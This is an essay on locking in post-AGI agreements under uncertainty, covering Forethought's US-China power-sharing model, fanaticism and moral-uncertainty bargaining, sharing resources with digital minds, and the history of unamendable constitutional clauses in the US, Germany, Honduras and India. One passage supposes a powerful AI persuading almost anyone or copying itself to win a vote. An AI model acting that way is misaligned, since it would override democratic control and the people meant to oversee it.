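Waiting normally helps because people know more when they choose. But some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) compares them to insurance. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy before lightning strikes the house, but not afterwards.

The main example is an agreement between the United States and China. Suppose each controls 10 units of resources and has a 50% chance of gaining an overwhelming lead. The winner will control 10,000 units and the loser 1. Forethought assumes that both governments value every tenfold increase equally, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. On that scale, 100 is halfway between 1 and 10,000, so the gamble is only as good as a guaranteed 100 units. An agreement to share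 equally would guarantee each side 5,000.

If the leader's chance of winning is *p*, the gamble is worth 10^(4*p*) units to the leader and 10^(4(1 − *p*)) to the other side. An agreement can divide the surplus, which is what remains of the 10,000 units after each side receives its amount.

| Leader's chance of winning | Value of the gamble to the leader | Value to the other side | Surplus from an agreement |
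|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Both sides prefer an equal split to the gamble as long as the leader's chance of winning is below about 92%. Above that, the leader will insist on more than half.

In this model, the surplus shrinks as the sides learn more. Suppose they start with even chances and then receive news that is equally likely to raise the American chance to 90% or lower it to 10%. Either way, the surplus falls from 9,800 to 6,016. Forethought shows that, for any starting odds, the expected surplus falls or stays the same if both sides have the same information and update on it rationally. If the leader wants to hold out for better terms, the weaker side can offer it a larger share to settle early, and both still gain.

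The surplus depends on the assumption about orders of magnitude. A government that valued every unit equally would value the gamble at 5,000.5 units and turn down the equal split. Forethought adds that outsiders who don't mind who wins should also welcome an agreement, because it avoids the dangers of a single ruler.

Private individuals could make similar agreements. Suppose Annie and Bob will each have 100 units if society gains access to huge new resources and 10 if it doesn't, with equal odds. Annie values every unit equally, while Bob cares as much about going from 1 unit to 10 as from 10 to 100. If Bob agrees to give Annie 30 units in the rich future and she agrees to give him 8 in the poor one, her average rises from 55 to 66. The deal also raises the value of Bob's prospects, from the equivalent of a guaranteed 31.6 units to 35.5.

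People could even make trades that depend on future moral discoveries. Suppose Ava and Ben each have 50 units of resources. Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that total utilitarianism, or something close to it, is correct, in which case each unit would do 100 times as much good. Ben, who has no strong moral views, agrees to give her all of his units if the theory proves correct, and she agrees to give him 6 of hers if it doesn't. Ava's expected impact almost doubles, from 545 to about 1,040, and Ben gains slightly on average. They would need a judge they both trust. Forethought suggests an AI model that would answer a question they had agreed on in advance.

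All of these agreements could be hard to enforce. Courts in most common-law countries generally won't enforce a promise to hand over income from a contract that doesn't exist yet, and no court can compel a great power. Forethought suggests that the United States and China could grow at the same pace and retaliate against small violations, use AI systems that commit each side to the terms, or build a joint enforcer. Forethought is more hopeful than not that some mixture of these would work, but thinks leaders may find the methods too strange to trust.

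In a comment on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of the paper, one reader proposes that the two countries instead build one superintelligent AI together and aim it at what is good, which would also solve the enforcement problem. Another reader replies that countries willing to cooperate that closely should first agree not to build one until there is broad agreement on how to make it safe.

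### Deciding before we are wise

Forethought mainly worries that people would make enormous decisions before understanding them. Society doesn't let children marry or take on debt for much the same reason. People who buy insurance know they may later wish they hadn't, but it is worse to realise that the reasoning was bad from the start, however things turned out. For example, someone might sell a claim to distant stars because they can't imagine a use for it, and then discover many. If AI does all the work by then, they could never earn enough to buy it back.

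The paper proposes several safeguards. Society could require people to pass a test showing that they understand an agreement before they sign it, though any such test would be controversial, as similar tests are for euthanasia and organ donation. A later court or AI model could cancel agreements that were clearly foolish given what people knew at the time, but it would be hard to tell a real mistake from the regret of someone who lost. Society could also restrict what people do with the resources they win, for example by banning weapons.

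A cap on the amount at stake is probably the most robust of these safeguards. If nobody may sign away more than 10% of their eventual claim, even the worst agreement leaves them with 90%. But a tenth of each side's resources is too little to insure a great power against losing everything. Forethought accepts that none of the safeguards is fully reliable and that they would block some good agreements. It still favours allowing some early agreements over allowing none, and is most enthusiastic about power-sharing between great powers.

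That conclusion fits some guarantees better than others. A cap on power is easiest to agree on while nobody knows who will need it, and may be impossible to agree on once someone has won. A rule about which kinds of mind people may create depends much less on who is ahead and much more on knowledge that nobody has yet. In terms of the earlier example, *q* is probably low for the cap and higher for the rule about minds.

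### Rules that people can change later

A floor doesn't have to be either permanent or absent. In the example of the rule worth 10 or −30, let *r* be the chance that later people remove the rule if it is wrong, and *s* the chance that they lose it even though it is right. Adopting the rule now is then worth

2 + 6*r* − 8*s*.

The table uses made-up chances for five designs, and assumes that a wrong rule does no harm before people remove it.

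| Design | Removed if wrong | Lost if right | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can change the rule | 0% | 0% | 2 |
| People can amend it, but with great difficulty | 50% | 5% | 4.6 |
| It expires unless people renew it | 95% | 30% | 5.3 |
| An ordinary majority can repeal it | 90% | 50% | 3.4 |
| A ruler can abolish it at will | 20% | 90% | −4 |

Even a 50% chance of correcting a mistake more than doubles the value of the rule. The ranking of the middle designs depends on the guesses. If the chance that a good rule expires were 40% instead of 30%, the rule that is very hard to amend would rank slightly ahead.

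Expiry dates work well when people forget about a rule or no longer see its point, because the rule lapses unless someone defends it. Their weakness is that everyone knows in advance when the protection will end. Forethought warns that both sides might race to be in the strongest position on that date, and that the agreement could collapse even sooner.

Staged renegotiation divides a large decision into smaller ones. The United States and China could start by sharing only the resources likely to be useful within 20 years, and promise to negotiate about the rest later. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. Forethought thinks this may be what made the treaty possible. But the new terms will favor whichever side is stronger by then. If one side has a 99% chance of winning outright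 when the talks begin, it can demand at least 91% of everything, while the other would settle for about 0.01%. The weaker side would then have lost most of its insurance by the time it needed it.

A rule that is very hard to amend doesn't create a deadline to race towards, but a minority can keep a bad rule in place. If repeal takes two thirds of the vote, a little over a third can block it. If renewal takes two thirds instead, a little over a third can end a good rule. So the drafters have to decide whether keeping a bad rule would be worse than losing a good one. Requiring a large majority may also offer little protection if a powerful AI can persuade almost anyone, or if one mind can make enough copies of itself to win the vote.

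Another approach is to fix the aim now and let someone else settle the details later. GovAI's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* looks for ways to do this in ordinary law, where unexpected events often spoil agreements. For example, a business might rent a neon sign for years and find it useless when a war brings a ban on lights at night. A contract can allow for such events by using a flexible standard or naming an independent judge. Similarly, a floor could promise everyone "enough for a good life" and leave a future body to decide what that means. But a powerful group could control that body and decide that very little is enough.

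Some clauses could be more permanent than others. A cap on power would be safer with no expiry date and very hard to amend, since the people it restrains would have the most to gain from waiting for it to lapse. A ban on altering human minds could expire after a few decades unless people renewed it, because the main danger there is that the drafters have misunderstood something. That arrangement still needs the cap on power to hold, because anyone who broke the cap would decide whether the ban survives.

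## How should tiny fractions of an enormous value be weighed?

According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book, the cosmic endowment (all reachable resources) could power at least 10⁸⁵ computing operations, enough for 10⁵⁸ human lives in digital form. Even a reserve of one part in 10¹² of those resources would be enough for 10⁴⁶ lives, or more than 10³⁶ for every person now alive.

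The fraction and the number of lives describe the same loss. The fraction seems small because we compare the loss with everything people could ever achieve, and the number of lives seems huge because we compare it with today's population. Neither comparison shows whether a floor is worth having, because that depends on how its gains compare with its losses when both are measured on the same scale.

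Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and *N* people will live good lives if it does. If the living waste the reserve, the guarantee loses 0.8 × 10⁻¹² × *N* lives on average. If the guarantee also raises the chance of survival by *d*, it gains about *d* × *N* lives. *N* cancels out, so the guarantee is worth having if *d* is more than 8 parts in 10¹³. This threshold is the same whether *N* is 10⁵⁸ or the 10⁵⁵ that Arbital's estimate implies. For the same reason, Bostrom could estimate that every second of delay loses 10²⁹ lives and still put safety ahead of speed.

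The absolute number matters when the gain doesn't grow with *N*. Suppose the guarantee only gives each of the 8 billion people now alive a good century they would otherwise miss. Someone who counts every life equally would reject it if the reserved stars could otherwise support more than 8 billion lives, as they could whenever *N* is above 8 × 10²¹.

### Tiny chances of enormous prizes

The reserve is a small but certain loss, whereas many other arguments about a floor involve a small chance of losing or gaining everything. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how hard such chances are to handle. In its example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 99.9%. The next ticket gives 100 years with a probability about 0.1% lower again, and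 so on. Each swap looks well worth the risk, but after 50,000 swaps the ticket has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, so its owner will almost certainly die that night.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to rank such gambles has at least one of these features:

- It is reckless, so any certain good, however large, is worth giving up for an arbitrarily small chance of something sufficiently better.
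- It is timid, so people may sometimes refuse any increase in the prize, however large, to avoid a minute increase in risk.
- It is non-transitive, so A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

Recklessness is nearly the same as what other philosophers call fanaticism, which means preferring a tiny chance of an enormous good to the certainty of a very large one. People who maximise expected value are fanatical if value has no upper limit. If value is bounded, they are timid, because increasing the size of a prize eventually adds almost no value.

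*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) illustrates the problem with a choice between two charities to give $2,000 to. One will certainly use the money to save someone from malaria. The other studies how to compute with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. This research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Someone who maximises expected value, with no upper limit on value, must choose the research, even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

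Wilkinson also finds this counterintuitive but argues that the alternatives are worse. If a certain gain of 1 is better than a 90% chance of 2, then a certain gain of 1,000 should presumably be better than a 90% chance of 2,000. Anyone who rejects fanaticism must either give up this rule or accept that a tiny change in probability can matter more than any change in the prize. Their choices may also depend on events they can't affect. If the limit applies to the total value of history, for example, the worth of saving a life today depends partly on how happy people were in ancient Egypt. Intuition is also a poor guide to small probabilities. Wilkinson cites evidence that jurors are as likely to convict when a fingerprint match has a 1 in 100 chance of being false as when the chance is 1 in 1,000,000.

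Fanaticism has its own absurdities. One example is a gamble with a ½ chance of yielding 2 units of value, a ¼ chance of 4, a ⅛ chance of 8, and so on forever. Its expected value is infinite, so a fanatic would consider the gamble better than any prize it could yield, and would trade whatever they won for another try. Beckstead and Thomas also imagine descendants who are almost sure that infinite value is impossible, and who can either build a wonderful utopia or keep looking for a way to achieve infinite value. Fanatics would probably devote nearly all their resources to the search and never stop. A guaranteed reserve would protect everyone else from rulers who reasoned this way.

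Forethought's Saturation View offers one solution, which is that the value of a world has a maximum. Someone guaranteed a tenth of that maximum should then refuse any gamble that has less than a 10% chance of success and yields nothing otherwise, however large the prize. In the devil's game, people would stop swapping once the only extra happiness left to gain came from near-copies of experiences that were already abundant. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* favours a middle position in which people may leave the options in some of these choices unranked.

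### Fanaticism for and against a floor

Tiny chances can count in favour of a floor as easily as against it. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) defines fanaticism for disasters as well as for enormous goods. In the disaster version, for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is worse than that outcome. If the reserve certainly wastes a trillionth of the future but has a 1 in 100 billion chance of preventing extinction, its expected gain is about ten times its expected loss. But if there is also a 2 in 100 billion chance that the reserve causes extinction, it does more harm than good in expectation. The decision then depends on the difference between two probabilities that nobody could estimate so precisely.

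Most of the risks people discuss are much larger. Nobody has to be a fanatic to care about a 20% chance that a ruler leaves everyone else with nothing, or a 1% chance that someone captures the floor's enforcer.

Fanaticism affects bans more than reserves. A reserve of a trillionth of all resources takes the same share however large the universe turns out to be, so a small chance of discovering vast new resources raises the value it forecloses and the value of everything else in the same proportion. A permanent ban rules out particular possibilities, so a fanatic could oppose any ban because of a 1 in 10³⁰ chance that the forbidden activity would be worth 10⁴⁰ times as much as everything else, or demand the same ban because of an equally remote chance that the activity would cause a disaster of that size.

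Views also differ on whether a certain loss of a trillionth of the stars is as bad as a 1 in 10¹² chance of losing everything. On a linear view, they are equally bad. If value has a low upper limit, so that a quarter of a star gets halfway to it, the gamble is about 4 × 10²² times as bad as the certain loss. Some philosophers would ignore such a small probability, in which case only the certain loss matters.

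### Comparing the stakes across moral views

Few people are sure which moral view is right. One way to handle this uncertainty is to average each future's value across the views, weighted by how likely each view is to be correct. This requires a common scale, which moral theories don't provide. For example, the best future might be ten times as good as another on one view and twice as good on a second, but these ratios don't show which view has more at stake.

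Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the problem with three utilitarian views, each with a one-third chance of being correct.

| Moral view | Worst feasible future | Extinction | Common-sense utopia | Best feasible future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits (linear) | −1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Limits on good and bad | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Limit on good only | −10,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

If all three views agree on the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future, common-sense utopia is worth

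(0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) ÷ 3 = 0.533.

A guaranteed common-sense utopia is then about as good as a 53% chance of the best feasible future with extinction otherwise. The linear view has almost no effect on this result, since replacing 0.0001 with the earlier 10⁻²² would still give 0.533.

A hypothetical safety-focused plan has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction. A hypothetical upside-focused plan has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The figures below treat eutopia as the best feasible future and dystopia as the worst.

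| Common scale | Safety-focused plan | Upside-focused plan |
|---|---|---|
| Views agree on the gap between extinction and the best future | 0.53 | −333 |
| Views have equal variance | slightly better | slightly worse |
| Pairwise comparison | 167 | 1,667 |

On the first scale, the upside-focused plan is far worse than extinction because of the view that limits only good. On that view, a 10% chance of dystopia is 1,000 times as bad as losing the best feasible future. If the plan's chance of dystopia were below about 1 in 20,000, and extinction were more likely by the same amount, it would be the better plan even on this scale. So a floor that only made dystopia less likely could reverse the choice.

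The second scale gives every view the same variation in value across possible outcomes, so that no view has higher stakes in general. The plans are nearly equal on this scale.

Pairwise comparison relies on something that two views have in common. The linear view and the view that limits only good both count additional suffering in full, so they presumably agree on how bad the worst future is. Setting that future's value at −10,000 on both views means multiplying every value on the linear view by 10,000. The two bounded views agree about good futures, so their values stay the same. The linear view now dominates, and common-sense utopia falls from 0.533 to less than 0.0003 of the value of the best feasible future. The upside-focused plan would be better even if it had a 30% chance of dystopia and no chance of extinction.

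Moorhouse and MacAskill find the first scale implausible because it depends on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to learn that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On the first scale, this discovery would have cut the linear view's weight in familiar choices to less than a billionth of what it had been, even though the discovery seemed to raise the stakes on that view. The other two scales give the linear view more influence over choices between good futures. But they draw no firm conclusion, and mention a possible reply. Someone with an unbounded view might care most about the possibility of a universe with vastly more value on offer than ours, and give up influence here in exchange for influence there.

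The reserve passes this test more easily than either plan. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a bad future in which the reserve would secure common-sense utopia. It then gains 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 on each of the two bounded views, or about 0.11 averaged across all three views. On the linear view, it loses at most a trillionth of the value of the best feasible future. The average loss would exceed the average gain only if the linear view's values were over 300 billion times as large as on the first scale, and pairwise comparison multiplies them by only 10,000.

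A different way of comparing the views could still reverse the result. If one star's worth of good lives has the same value on the linear and bounded views, the best feasible future is worth about 10²² times as much on the linear view as on the bounded ones, so the linear view alone determines the result. The reserve would then be worth having only if it did some other good, such as lowering the risk of extinction by about one part in 10¹².

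Beckstead and Thomas show that giving a fanatical view a low probability doesn't avoid fanaticism. Suppose people maximise expected value across moral views, and always prefer an option that is at least as good on every view and better on one. Their overall values must then be a weighted sum of the values on each view. If value has no upper limit on one of those views, the sum has no upper limit either, so even someone who is 99.9% sure that value is bounded would have to be a fanatic.

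### Letting moral views bargain

Another approach is to imagine a parliament where delegates for different moral theories negotiate. Bostrom (2009) sketched a version in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and thought the metaphor seemed roughly right but not literally correct. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops a version in which a proposal with 40% of the votes has a 40% chance of winning. Since the majority might lose, it can't ignore the minority, and both have a reason to compromise.

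*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) applies the Nash solution, a standard rule from economics. The rule selects the deal with the largest product of both sides' gains over what they would get without a deal. Multiplying all of one side's values by a million would multiply every product by a million, so the rule would still select the same deal. This means the rule can be applied without deciding which side has more at stake.

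To see how this works for a floor, suppose one side has a linear view and the other has a bounded view on which a quarter of a star gets halfway to the limit. Both have equal weight, and neither gets anything without a deal. If the bounded side receives *n* of the 10²² stars, the product to maximise is

(1 − *n* ÷ 10²²) × *n* ÷ (*n* + ¼).

The best deal gives the bounded side about 50 billion stars, roughly six for each living person, and reduces the linear side's value by only 5 parts in 10¹². The Nash solution can also weight each side by its probability. The bounded side then receives about 5 billion stars if the linear view is 99% likely to be right, and about 500 billion if it is 1% likely. A guarantee of one star per person is therefore close to what the two sides would agree on, even if one view is much more likely than the other.

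Bargaining avoids some fanatical results, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's draft tentatively concluded that averaging across theories was better overall. The published *Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* leaves open which is better if the averaging uses a scale based on the structure of each theory's values, as the variance method does.

*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) explores a version that first divides your resources among the theories in proportion to your confidence in each. The Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* considers a similar division for a donor torn between global health and the long-term future. On one proposal, 60% of her donations would go to global health. Dividing stars this way would work badly without trade, because a bounded view with a 50% chance of being right would receive 5 × 10²¹ of them and have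 almost no use for most. But its representatives could trade nearly all of those stars for things they valued more, such as protection for people on Earth.

### Sharing with digital minds

Shulman and Bostrom apply a similar idea to actual groups in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. Digital minds could think thousands or millions of times faster than people, and live well on much less. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds alive for a year, there would be a powerful argument for giving the energy to the digital minds. Ordinary fairness could leave humans with very little. If digital minds multiplied quickly, a basic income shared equally with them would fall below what a human needs to survive. If the government instead spent the money where it did the most good, it might pay for a year of a digital mind's life rather than a day of a human's.

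Under their split of 99.99% for digital minds and 0.01% for humans, humans might still get 90% of what they want. Humans should therefore prefer the split to a contest for the whole universe unless they have more than a 90% chance of winning. A total utilitarian who wants everything to go to digital minds should prefer the split unless the digital minds have more than a 99.99% chance of winning. The human share would be 10¹⁸ stars, or 100 million times the reserve of a trillionth, so humans could be offered much less and a deal would still be possible.

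A bargain can fail if one side is almost certain to win or can break the agreement later. Shulman and Bostrom suggest designing digital minds that want to honour the agreement, but they recognise that people might object to this kind of control, just as many would be uneasy about parents who genetically engineered their children to be loyal. Shulman and Bostrom see two differences from the parents' case. People who build a digital mind have to choose its preferences somehow, because there may be no natural default, and they might be able to give it a concern for humans that doesn't conflict with its other desires.

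Two linear views are also hard to reconcile when they have different best uses for every star. If they have equal weight, the Nash solution would give each side half the stars, which is no better for either than a coin toss for all of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that some opposing sides could do better by creating things they both value. For example, people who care only about happiness and people who care only about wisdom could agree to create minds that are both very happy and very wise. But this won't help if each view's best use of a star is highly specific.

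People who think a single star's worth of suffering would ruin the future can't accept any division of the stars, however large their own share. They need a ban on such suffering that covers everyone's stars.

Early bargaining could also make a small guarantee acceptable to people who would later demand much more. People today might agree to a deal that gives them long, comfortable lives, because they want those far more than distant galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that once the same people are very rich, their remaining wants may grow in proportion to their resources and be much harder to satisfy.

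### Does it matter who already exists?

The 10⁴⁶ lost lives matter morally only if failing to create someone is a loss. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people." On this strict person-affecting view, a reserve for the living forecloses nothing that matters, even if it prevents an enormous number of future lives. But the view also implies that we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, so most people would reject it.

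A weaker view gives existing people extra weight without ignoring everyone else. If the reserve's only benefit is a good century for each of 8 billion people, each existing life would have to count for more than 10³⁶ possible ones to outweigh 10⁴⁶ possible lives. Counting it a thousand or a million times as much would not change the conclusion. Anyone who still thinks the reserve is justified must believe that value is bounded, that the reserve has other benefits, or that existing people have a claim that no number of possible lives can outweigh.

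Person-affecting views also give weak support to a *permanent* preference for today's population. Once digital minds exist, they are existing people too. Some could run fast enough to experience thousands of years in each calendar year, so they could have strong claims to the reserved resources. Drafters who want to keep those resources for the people alive when AGI arrived would need a different reason.

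On asymmetric views, creating a miserable life is bad, but creating a happy one isn't good in itself. Someone with such a view should think that the reserve forecloses little of value and that a ban on minds built to suffer is very valuable, even if the ban greatly burdened people already alive. Other versions require the future to contain at least as much happiness as suffering. In these versions, happy new lives matter because they can compensate for miserable ones, so losing some of them is a serious problem only if happiness and suffering would otherwise be nearly equal.

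### Guarantees as rights

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gains more from any sacrifice than its victims lose. Utilitarianism seems to require everyone to sacrifice themselves to it, which Nozick found unacceptable. Shulman and Bostrom note that on many rights-based views, giving it your own possessions would be generous but not required, and taking other people's possessions to give to it would be wrong. People with a right to their homes and livelihoods don't have to prove that nobody else could use the resources better.

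This supports some guarantees more clearly than others. People have a strong claim to their bodies, and to the land and air they already depend on. Their right to a distant star that nobody has visited is much less obvious. A rights-based floor might therefore protect life on Earth and guarantee nothing beyond it, unless everyone alive owns the universe in common.

It would also be hard to reserve such rights for humans. Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose that two beings with the same abilities and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. If so, a digital copy of a human mind would have the same basic rights as the original. Shulman and Bostrom nonetheless think special protection for humans could be a reasonable compromise. They note that societies already support some minorities at considerable expense, such as the elderly, white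 rhinos and the British Royal Family. They are less happy with theories that base rights on bargaining power, which would offer little to humans who had become weak.

Even people who firmly believe in rights have to make some tradeoffs. A right to a good life doesn't settle how powerful its enforcer should be, or how much risk of tyranny people should accept to make violations rarer. If nobody may take even the smallest chance of violating a right, almost every action is forbidden, and tiny probabilities dominate decisions just as they do for a fanatic. Many people think that rights can give way when the stakes are high enough. They would have to decide whether 10⁴⁶ lives that never begin count as a loss that could override a right.

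## What became of constitutional rules meant never to change?

People have written permanent guarantees into law since the American state constitutions of 1776 and 1777. An unamendable clause is one that nobody may change, even through the procedure for amending the rest of the constitution. ConstitutionNet's *Limitations to constitutional amendments* warns that even a united parliament with strong public support may have no lawful way to alter such a clause.

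The legal scholar Yaniv Roznai examined 742 national constitutions written between 1789 and 2015 and found clauses meant never to change in 212, more than a quarter. About a sixth of the constitutions written before 1945 had one, compared with more than half of those written since 1989. Suteu (2017), in *Eternity clauses in post-conflict and post-authoritarian constitution-making*, notes that these clauses appeal strongly to people drafting a constitution after a war or a dictatorship. People drafting a floor as AGI arrives would be in a similar position, because they would know what they feared but not who would hold power next.

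### Who enforces a permanent rule?

In some countries, courts strike down amendments that violate permanent constitutional rules, while in others politicians mostly enforce the rules themselves. Norway's 1814 constitution, for example, forbids amendments that contradict its principles or spirit, and parliament has largely decided for itself what that means.

Sometimes nobody enforces the rule. In 1884, France banned any proposal to abolish its republican form of government. After the German invasion in 1940, parliament gave Marshal Pétain the power to write a new constitution anyway, and the Republic ended. France's present constitution contains a similar ban, but the Constitutional Council ruled in 2003 that it had no power to review amendments.

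Judges in India and Colombia, however, have blocked amendments even though their constitutions have no unamendable clauses. So Roznai's count includes some unenforced rules and misses others that courts enforce.

### The United States: slavery and the Senate

The US Constitution, drafted in 1787, stopped Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, and Article V ruled out any amendment that would let it act sooner. Individual states could still ban the trade, and most did. But South Carolina reopened it in 1803, and traders brought in about 40,000 Africans before 1808. Congress banned the trade from 1 January 1808, the first day it could. The expiry date limited the damage, but it did nothing for the people already brought in or their descendants.

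Article V also guarantees that no state will lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent, and this protection has no end date. In 1790, the largest state had about 13 times as many people as the smallest. The ratio is now almost 70, and states with less than a fifth of the population can elect a majority of senators.

Equal votes in the Senate helped protect slavery too. In 1846 and 1847, the House voted to ban slavery from land taken from Mexico. The Senate, where slave states had at least half the seats, never agreed. A Senate based on population might have agreed, though the small states might never have joined the union without equal votes.

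Nobody has seriously tried to remove this guarantee. Some lawyers think the country could remove it in two steps, first repealing the protection and then the equal votes, because Article V doesn't protect its own wording. But any amendment is difficult. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* counts 15 amendments in the first third of the Constitution's history, seven in the second and five in the third.

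In March 1861, after seven southern states had seceded, Congress approved another rule meant to be permanent, the Corwin Amendment. It would have barred any later amendment that let Congress abolish slavery within a state. Almost 4 million people were enslaved at the time. Abraham Lincoln said in his first inaugural address that he had no objection to making this protection "irrevocable". Only a few states ratified it before the Civil War made it moot, and in 1865 the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery.

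If the states had ratified the Corwin Amendment, opponents of slavery would have had to repeal it first, persuade a court to read it narrowly, or ignore it. Its supporters hoped it would prevent a war. People drafting a floor in a hurry could make a similar mistake, accepting a terrible clause because it seemed minor compared with the catastrophe they hoped to avoid.

### Germany: human dignity and democracy

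In 1933, the German parliament gave Hitler dictatorial powers with the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution. The people who drafted West Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, wanted to make that impossible. Its Article 79(3) forbids any amendment that affects the principles of human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. It also protects the division of the country into states that have a say in making national laws.

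Two thirds of both houses of parliament can change almost everything else, and they have amended the Basic Law about 70 times. The Federal Constitutional Court has never struck down an amendment under Article 79(3). In 2004, for example, it upheld one that let the police bug private homes, though it rejected much of the implementing law.

The clause has probably limited Germany most in its dealings with the European Union. In 2009, the Court ruled that Germany could not join a European federal state unless its people adopted a new constitution. That would be a real drawback if most Germans wanted to join such a state, but they would still have a lawful way to do so.

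The Basic Law itself was meant to be temporary. Kommers explains in *The Basic Law* that its drafters avoided the word "constitution" because they expected a reunited Germany to replace it. In 1990, East Germany joined the existing state instead, and the Basic Law stayed in force. It's hard to say how much Article 79(3) has contributed to German democracy since then, because no two-thirds majority has tried to abolish democracy.

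### Honduras: one term for every president

Honduras's 1982 constitution limited presidents to one term in their lifetime, and Article 374 prohibited amending that limit. Under Article 239, officials who even proposed changing it lost their posts immediately and could not hold public office for ten years. The drafters feared a strongman who would stay in power indefinitely and use his position to tilt elections.

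In 2009, President Manuel Zelaya announced a non-binding poll as a first step towards an assembly to write a new constitution. Opponents accused him of seeking re-election. *From an unconstitutional constitutional amendment to an unconstitutional constitution?* (2019) points out that he never said he wanted to change the term limit. The Supreme Court ordered him to stop, but he went ahead, and the army flew him to Costa Rica. His opponents cited Article 239 to justify his removal, but almost every foreign government called it a coup. According to *Events of 2011*, a truth commission later concluded that excessive force had killed 12 people in the aftermath.

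According to the Honduran news site Revistazo, the commission also saw a problem with the unamendable articles because their wording seemed to rule out even an elected assembly with power to rewrite the whole constitution. The commissioners recommended treating such an assembly as above the existing constitution.

Politicians instead got around the rule through the Supreme Court. In 2012, on the initiative of the National Party, which had opposed Zelaya, Congress illegally replaced four of the five judges in the court's constitutional chamber. By 2015 the party wanted its own president, Juan Orlando Hernández, to run again, and its politicians challenged the ban. The chamber ruled that punishing people for proposing a change violated their freedom of expression. It then set aside the term limit and the ban on amending it.

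Landau and Sheppard (2015), in *The Honduran Constitutional Chamber's Decision Erasing Presidential Term Limits*, argue that the objection to punishing speech gave the judges no reason to remove the limit itself. The judges had used the punishment of speech, the drafters' most extreme protection, as an excuse to remove all the others. Landau and Sheppard add that the ruling may have deprived Honduras of its best chance of wider reform, since politicians who wanted longer terms no longer needed a new constitution to get them.

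Hernández ran in 2017 and officially won by 1.53 percentage points, but observers from the Organization of American States said they could not be sure who had won. Large protests followed. *Human rights violations in the context of the 2017 elections in Honduras* (2018), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), counts at least 23 deaths and finds that security forces shot at least 16 of the victims. The report mentions the ruling as one source of public anger, but suspicions of fraud set off the protests, so the deaths cannot be attributed solely to breaking the rule.

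In 2021, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights concluded that nobody has a human right to unlimited re-election. But the 2015 ruling remains in force, while the text of the 1982 constitution still contains the ban (Mendoza, *La herencia de JOH*, 2026). Mejía Rivera, in *La ilegitimidad de la reelección presidencial* (2026), accuses the judges of usurping the people's authority. In July 2026, an opposition member of Congress introduced a bill to set new limits (La Prensa, *Diputada hondureña propone regular la reelección presidencial*, 2026). Honduras has therefore suffered from the rule's rigidity and also lost the protection the rule was meant to provide.

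Colombia did better because the independence of its judges mattered more than the strength of its constitution's wording. The constitution had no unamendable term limit, and President Álvaro Uribe had already amended it once to allow himself a second term. In 2010, the Constitutional Court blocked a referendum on a third, and Uribe left office peacefully.

### India: a permanent rule made by judges

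India's constitution has no unamendable clause. In 1967, its Supreme Court ruled that Parliament could not use amendments to take away fundamental rights. Indira Gandhi's government responded in 1971 with amendments to reverse that ruling and limit the Court's power. In the *Kesavananda Bharati* case of 1973, the Court decided by seven votes to six that Parliament may amend any part of the constitution but may not destroy its "basic structure". The next day, the government passed over three senior judges who had ruled against it and appointed a more favourable chief justice, according to Verfassungsblog's *50 Years of Kesavananda Bharti*.

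Gandhi's government declared an emergency in 1975 and suspended many civil liberties. Parliament then passed an amendment that barred the courts from reviewing any future amendment. The Supreme Court struck down that provision in 1980. In Governance Now's *The Constitution cannot be altered* (2026), the retired judge Abhay Oka calls *Kesavananda Bharati* the "one judgment that has saved democracy in India". That probably gives the Court too much credit. The Court let the government detain people without a hearing during the emergency, and it was voters who removed Gandhi in 1977.

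The constitution can still change under the doctrine. Parliament has amended it more than 60 times since 1973, according to Next IAS, a site for civil service candidates. *Kesavananda Bharti Case*, published by a similar site, IAS Gyan, counts 16 decisions that tested amendments against the doctrine. Nine of those decisions upheld the amendments.

The basic structure doctrine's greater drawbacks are the uncertainty it creates and the power it gives to judges. The Court has never issued a complete list of basic features, and each judge in the 1973 majority had a different list. According to Verfassungsblog, India could still replace its parliamentary system with a presidential one if its citizens wanted to. But Tewari (2025), in *It is time to formally incorporate the basic structure doctrine*, includes parliamentary democracy among the features that the judges named. Whether India could make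 this change will remain uncertain until the Court rules on such an amendment.

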